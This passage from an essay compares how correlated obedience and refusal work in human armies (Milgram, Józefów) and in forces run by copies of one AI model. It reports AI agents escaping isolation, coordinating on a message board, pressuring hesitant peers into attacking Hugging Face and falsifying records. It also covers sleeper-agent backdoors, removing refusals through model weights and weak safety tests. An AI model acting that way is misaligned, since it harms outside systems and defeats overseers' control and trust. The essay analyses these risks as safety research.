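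Treating the 21 experiments as 21 units gives a ρ of about 0.22. At that value, a force of any size in a single shared situation would count as at most four or five independent deciders. This is only illustrative, because Milgram designed the experiments to differ and they are not a sample of the situations soldiers meet. But it shows how much a setting can make strangers act alike, even when they take part on different days.

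### What the laboratory leaves out

Milgram's subjects had met their companions a few minutes earlier and would probably never see them again, but soldiers have to eat, sleep and perhaps fight alongside the men they disappoint. Browning argues that an experimenter could hardly reproduce this, because it would require real comradeship between the subject and the actors. Milgram also did not test a weak but well-liked authority who invited people to leave while their comrades stayed, as happened at Józefów.

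Real comrades probably have more influence than strangers, whether they obey or refuse. Refusing is harder in a close unit that is obeying than it would be among strangers, but continuing to obey might also be harder there if several respected men refuse.

The proportion of refusers also differed between Milgram's experiment and Józefów. In the experiment, two of the three teachers refused, leaving only the subject. At Józefów, the first policeman to step forward was one of nearly 500. The experiment doesn't show how many refusers a platoon or a battalion would need before most of its members joined them.

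The experimenter told Milgram's subjects that the shocks, though painful, would cause no permanent damage, whereas the men at Józefów knew they were killing people. But Milgram's subjects had no serious punishment to fear and had not spent years hearing propaganda against the learner. Some of these differences should make soldiers more likely to obey than Milgram's subjects, and others less likely, so his percentages are a poor forecast for any army, though his comparisons between experiments are more useful.

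### Disbelief and departures from the script

Critics of Milgram doubt that his subjects believed they were hurting anyone. Milgram wrote that nearly all of them did. On average they rated the pain of the last shocks 13.42 on a scale of 1 to 14, and many sweated, trembled or had fits of nervous laughter. But Haslam and colleagues point out that many participants seem to have been sceptical, and that Milgram himself described some of the experiments in his notes as hard to take seriously.

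If the sceptics were more willing to go on, the 65% figure is too high. The comparison would still show the effect of the two refusers if disbelief was about equally common with and without them, but it may not have been. Seeing two people walk out in protest could have convinced a doubtful subject that the learner was really suffering, and he might have stopped for that reason rather than to follow them. A comrade's refusal could likewise change how a soldier sees the order.

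Recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four standard replies and argued with subjects who wanted to stop. Some of what Milgram counted as obedience therefore resulted from long persuasion, which weakens the claim that a few polite phrases were enough to make people obey. This matters less for the comparison between experiments, unless the experimenter gave up more easily after two people had already left, as a tired officer might.

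The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments* notes that Milgram's famous obedience rate comes from a single experiment with 40 people. Across the series the average was 43%, so most subjects disobeyed. This is a fair correction to the popular account, but the average means little by itself. More experiments in which somebody else gave the shocks would have raised it, and more in which companions refused would have lowered it.

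### Engaged followership

Milgram came to believe that his subjects had entered an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as the instrument of someone else's will and no longer feels fully responsible for what he does. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam reject this. In their view, known as engaged followership, people go on because they identify with the experimenter and believe in the scientific purpose he represents.

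The experimenter's four standard replies to reluctant subjects provide evidence against the agentic state, the idea that people who obey become instruments of authority. The first three replies were requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and they often worked. The fourth was a plain order, and subjects who heard it refused. If subjects had been obedient instruments, the order should have worked best. *Shock Treatment*, an article critical of the agentic state, adds a historical argument. Research on Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps, indicates that he believed in his work and pursued it with initiative rather than simply following instructions.

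Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram's explanation. They argue that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, and that the fourth reply failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that subjects could leave at any time. They also cite an experiment in which subjects who were told the memory test was commercial market research obeyed just as often as those who thought they were serving science. Committed followers would probably have shown less distress than Milgram's subjects did, although a person can believe in a cause and still be distressed by what it requires.

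Neither explanation fits all the evidence. When Milgram's subjects divided the responsibility for the learner's pain, the obedient ones gave only slightly more of it to the experimenter than to themselves, which the agentic state doesn't easily explain. But they answered after the experiment, when they had had time to feel guilty.

A third, simpler explanation is that many people may obey because they dread a confrontation. In an analysis that Grzyb and Dolinski report, an average of about 55% of subjects obeyed to the end when stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, compared with about 11% when it did not. This dread may help explain why some policemen and soldiers who could not refuse an officer to his face slipped away or missed on purpose. It could also explain part of the two refusers' influence, since they had already confronted the experimenter.

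How widely people would act together depends on why they obey. Soldiers who obey because they share a cause may stop together, even in distant units, when they lose faith in it. If they obey because they fear a confrontation, their response depends more on who is standing in front of them and whether anyone else has spoken up first.

### Later experiments

For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer repeat Milgram's full procedure, so Grzyb and Dolinski used ten switches instead of 30 and stopped at 150 volts. Their 80 Polish volunteers were half men and half women. In the usual arrangement, where the subject only tests the learner, 36 of 40 pressed all ten switches. The other 40 first taught the learner the words, which the researchers expected to create a bond and a sense of responsibility, and 31 of them pressed all ten. The difference was not statistically significant, though subjects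 who had taught the learner needed more prompting. The study shows that high obedience up to 150 volts is not limited to 1960s America, but it did not include companions who refused.

Researchers have also used virtual reality to get round the ethical problem. In *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* (Neyret, Navarro and colleagues, 2020), 60 men gave shocks to a virtual woman while three virtual men urged them on. A week earlier, 20 of them had twice gone through a scene in which the same virtual men harassed a woman in a bar, first as one of the group and then as the woman. Another 20 had been one of the men both times, and the last 20 had seen only an empty bar. Those who had been the woman gave about half as many shocks as those who had been one of the men both times.

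People under the same group pressure may respond differently depending on their past experiences. A shared formative experience could make the members of a unit alike in how easily their comrades sway them. However, all 60 men faced the same three companions, so the experiment can't show how much difference the companions made.

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar avoids the problem of disbelief by having volunteers take turns giving and receiving real but mild shocks, without deceiving them. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), she and her colleagues asked people to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. Their estimates were longer when the experimenter had ordered them to press the key than when they had chosen to. Psychologists treat this as a sign that people feel less strongly that they caused the result.

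Caspar later ran similar tests with Belgian military personnel, reported in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (2020). The results suggested that working in a strict hierarchy can weaken the sense of agency even when people choose freely, but trained officers did not show this effect. In later work in Rwanda, she has studied what distinguishes people who refuse harmful orders from those who follow them. The 2016 and 2020 experiments may help explain why whole armies are prone to obey, but they do not measure how far one soldier's choice depends on another's, because they varied the orders and the participants, not the behaviour of comrades.

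### Asking soldiers what they would do

Asking soldiers directly is much easier than running experiments. In the Amherst poll, four in five US troops understood that they had a duty to disobey illegal orders, but far fewer said they would disobey a specific order, such as one to shoot civilians.

Milgram's research gives a strong reason to distrust people's predictions of whether they would obey. Milgram described his experiment to 40 adults who had not taken part and asked how they would behave. All 40 said they would defy the experimenter at some point, and none expected to go beyond 300 volts. Of the 40 men who took part in the experiment, 14 defied the experimenter. People were no better at predicting what others would do. A class of Yale psychology students expected about 1% of subjects to reach 450 volts, and a group of psychiatrists expected one in a thousand.

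The people who made these predictions were probably sincere. They were describing their values, and they could see the whole situation in advance. The subjects went through it one switch at a time, starting with a shock too weak to matter, and had to decide with the experimenter beside them. Similarly, a soldier polled about "an order to shoot civilians" already knows what the order amounts to. In a real operation he may hear that he is enforcing a curfew or clearing a village of partisans.

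If soldiers' stated willingness to disobey shrank in practice as much as it did in Milgram's research, the third to a half in the Amherst poll would become roughly 12 to 18%, but nobody knows whether it would. The troops were already much less confident than Milgram's 40 adults that they would disobey, perhaps because they have some experience of following orders and some have had training in the laws of war.

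A soldier who says he would obey could also be wrong, because he may be imagining that everyone around him obeys. Most of Milgram's subjects refused once two companions had. A more informative poll would ask each soldier what he would do if his sergeant obeyed, if two men in his squad refused, and if the next company had already gone home. The answers would still be hypothetical, but comparing them might show how much each soldier expects his decision to depend on other people's.

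## Forces run by copies of one AI model

Every ruler and commander in the cases so far needed other people to do the killing. Several writers on AI argue that this need has always restrained rulers and that automated forces would remove the restraint. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a head of state or the head of an AI company could seize power with AI systems loyal only to him. Earlier plotters needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. A related worry is that machines sharing one model and one source of updates could all fail at once.

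### Why rulers have needed people who might refuse

The argument that rulers depend on the cooperation of their forces is much older than AI. David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler who orders a mass killing needs people to pass on the order, move the troops and fire, and any of them may refuse, delay or warn the victims. If he doubts that they will obey, he may never give the order, and such restraint leaves almost no trace in the historical record.

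If machines move and fire in place of soldiers, far fewer people have to agree to take part. About 200,000 soldiers took part in the Beijing operation, and Straus estimates a similar number of perpetrators in Rwanda. An automated force would still need engineers, mechanics and operators, but most of them would work far from the victims and might not know what the force would be ordered to do next.

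These people could still refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon lost a supplier, but other contractors continued the work.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties. A few people inside an AI company could train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve the state. Every copy would have the same hidden loyalty, including copies the army bought in good faith. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that would break the law for whoever they serve "AI henchmen". An AI agent lacks the scruples or fear of prison that may restrain a human henchman, unless its developers build in something equivalent.

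No army yet consists of copies of one AI model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes, however, that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies and already sell software that assigns tasks to drones. Fujimoto and Benz expect the most advanced models to become part of existing military tools.

### How one update reaches every unit

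An update usually starts when a developer changes something, such as the model, its standing instructions or a file of rules. Software then checks the change, and the developer adds a digital signature and puts the update on a server. Each machine downloads the update, checks the signature and installs it. The signature proves who sent the update, but not that it is harmless. Someone who controls the signing key, or who can alter the update before the developer signs it, can therefore send a harmful update to every machine through the normal process.

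An ordinary fault can spread in the same way. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a file of new detection rules. One rule needed 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing piece, it read memory it should not have read. The program runs in the core of Windows, so this error crashed the whole computer.

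In an analysis published that August, CrowdStrike found that its checking software had passed the file because the software was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 pieces. Earlier files of the same type had worked because none of them used the 21st.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, or less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. On 25 July, about a week after the fault spread, CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows sensors were working again.

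The file did not crash computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes, or those running Mac or Linux. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not files of this kind. A staged release would have limited the damage. If the file had gone first to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed and the company could have stopped there. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases.

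They offer less protection against a malicious update, which can stay inactive until it has reached every machine. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid code in updates to network software from the company SolarWinds. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The code could stay inactive for up to two weeks, so testers who tried the update on a few machines for a few days might have noticed nothing wrong.

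A crash like the one caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update would stop an automated army, which might save the people it was about to attack. Turning the army against civilians requires a change that keeps the machines working but alters whom they will attack, which is harder to do by accident. But a ruler who legally controls the updates does not need to hide the change from the machines, only from any people who could stop him.

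### How alike AI systems behave

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The copies can still act differently because each sees different information and developers usually add some randomness to the choice of words. So the intraclass correlation between copies can be high but below 1.

Models from different developers are also more alike than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make the same mistakes, as did larger, more accurate models from different companies.

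The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that two models fail together. A shared mistake in an exam also does not show that two models would obey the same order to kill. But the figure does suggest that an army which buys models from three companies gets fewer than three independent judgements.

Other research supports this. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. This is a problem if one AI system supervises another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

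### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best evidence of AI agents acting together outside a planned experiment comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents difficult computer-security tasks. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own and was supposed to be isolated from the others. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

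Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Two of them work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol seem to have joined the attack less readily. They made up about 10% of the agents whose records showed contact with the main message board (122 of 1,196), but only about 5% of the attackers. The difference may also reflect when the agents were running, since some had stopped before the attack began.

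Nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Their instructions were to solve each task in one specified way, so the attack was closer to mass disobedience than to obedience. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped for that reason.

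The share of agents that took part depends on which agents one counts:

| Agents counted | Number | Joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents given the tasks | Tens of thousands | A small minority |
| Agents that used the main message board from 8 to 13 July | About 1,200 | About 700 (58%) |
| Agents active there for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The 58% figure includes agents that stopped running before the attack or arrived late, so the last row better measures how agents responded when they could join. Even in that row, up to about 50 agents stayed out. At least one other agent considered the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another continued with the attack but, because of the ethical risk, chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

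Participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent reported a breakthrough and others saw the report. The timing suggests some shared influence, but one incident can't establish how strongly the agents' decisions were correlated, just as one day's count can't establish this for a human unit.

Much of the similarity also came from the agents' situation. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues used AI software to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software classified 97 as seeking information about how the test would be scored, 25 as having been assigned work by another agent, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications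 in detail.

The agents could also influence one another directly. OpenAI describes one that paused because it recognised that it should not harm outside systems, until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Agents also risked failing their own tasks when others asked them to, and one reasoned that "We should obey collective." A machine force could therefore develop something like peer pressure, although sounding like a soldier in its reasoning does not prove that an agent has a soldier's motives.

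Training probably contributed too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that training may have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour involved. All copies of a model share anything it learns this way, even before they exchange any messages. Axios also reports that in a separate test another internal OpenAI model gave itself administrator access. But that model used something earlier agents had left behind, so its conduct was not independent of theirs.

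The counts of agents that joined the attack are probably roughly right, but the explanations of why they joined are less certain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. The records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out deception.

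### Human and machine forces compared

The comparison below assumes that one organisation can update every machine. If each unit ran a different model from a separate supplier, the machine column would look more like the human one.

| Question | Human forces | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| How does a common cause arrive? | Through orders, training, shared beliefs and comrades | Through training, a shared instruction or an update |
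| How fast does it spread? | Over hours for an order, often days or longer for training | Within minutes or hours if the machines are connected |
| Can individuals evade quietly? | Often, if nobody checks | Only if the system is inclined to and monitoring misses it |
| Can the ruler replace refusers? | Yes, with other people or units | Yes, by changing or replacing the model |
| Can anyone test behaviour beforehand? | Only roughly | Yes, repeatedly, but the tests may mislead |

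Officers who pass on an order can reinterpret it, as Frankental did at Kafr Qasim, whereas an update reaches every machine in the same form. The same channel can also stop a machine force quickly. OpenAI shut down the main model involved in the July attack and restricted access to its weights, which disabled every copy at the same time. But OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems.

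A machine's records would make quiet evasion like that at Kafr Bara and Jaljulya harder to hide, but records are not always reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents had falsified entries in about 7% of their records, all apparently in small tests. The agents were trying to get better scores, not to spare anyone. A system that can hide a refusal from its commander could also hide an attack from the people meant to prevent it.

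A human commander who refuses has to be persuaded or replaced, and the Chinese leadership needed five days in 1989 to formally dismiss General Xu. Changing a machine's behaviour may take less time and fewer people. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed, in 13 models whose weights were public, that one small change inside a model could largely remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a ruler who has the weights can keep trying without the model's consent or the public's knowledge.

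A developer can give a model a thousand simulated orders to commit a massacre and count how often it refuses, which nobody could do with a battalion. Rare behaviour is still easy to miss. If a model attacks civilians once in every 1,000 trials on average, a test of 100 trials has about a 90% chance of showing no attacks. A force of 5,000 copies, each facing that situation once, would produce about five attacks.

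Test results also depend on the setting. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used for ChatGPT, according to the security news site CyberScoop. A good result in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. An army would use its own instructions and software, and it could change them after the test.

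A model can also behave well until a particular signal appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, so passing ordinary safety tests is poor evidence against a secret loyalty. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that such triggers arise by accident.

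Fujimoto and Benz compare checking whether an AI system is safe with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system will not cause harm. Researchers can examine how a model works internally, but experts do not agree that the results are conclusive. A government planning to misuse its own forces would also have little reason to let outsiders inspect them.

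### If every machine refused

The same uniformity could protect civilians. If the model were trained to reliably refuse to massacre people, every copy would refuse, and the ruler could not replace a reluctant unit with a willing one. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when users order them. Davidson and his co-authors want rules against AI helping with coups, and audits to detect secret loyalties.

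Whether human units or machines offer more protection against a massacre depends on how many refusals it takes to stop one. Suppose the machines' built-in refusal has a 50% chance of working, and works in either all of them or none. Suppose also that ten human units decide independently, each with a 20% chance of refusing. If one refusal is enough, the chance of stopping the massacre is 89% with the human units and 50% with the machines. If four are needed, the chance falls to 12% with the human units and stays at 50% with the machines.

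A model could refuse to carry out a massacre only if it recognised one, and the order might describe the killing as enforcing a curfew or fighting partisans. A ruler could also divide the work so that one system identifies people, another assigns targets and a third controls the weapons. Each system's task might look lawful by itself. Human forces also divide the work, but the person who does the killing usually sees the victims.

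Enemies who learned what triggered a built-in refusal might also stop a legitimate defence by making their soldiers look like civilians. In simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025), which Fujimoto and Benz describe, AI models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Those models are now old and were tested in simulations rather than in war, but the results give some reason for caution about letting machines overrule people. A system that can refuse an order to kill might also keep attacking after being told to stop.

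Most of all, whoever controls the model's updates would have to be unable to remove its refusal. One safeguard would be to divide the signing key among, say, five people from the army, the courts and the legislature. Suppose each independently has a 20% chance of refusing to sign an update that removes the refusal. If any three signatures are enough, the update will go through about 94% of the time. If all five must sign, it will go through about 33% of the time, but one person could also block an urgent repair. And a ruler who can dismiss the keyholders can keep replacing them until he has the signatures he needs.
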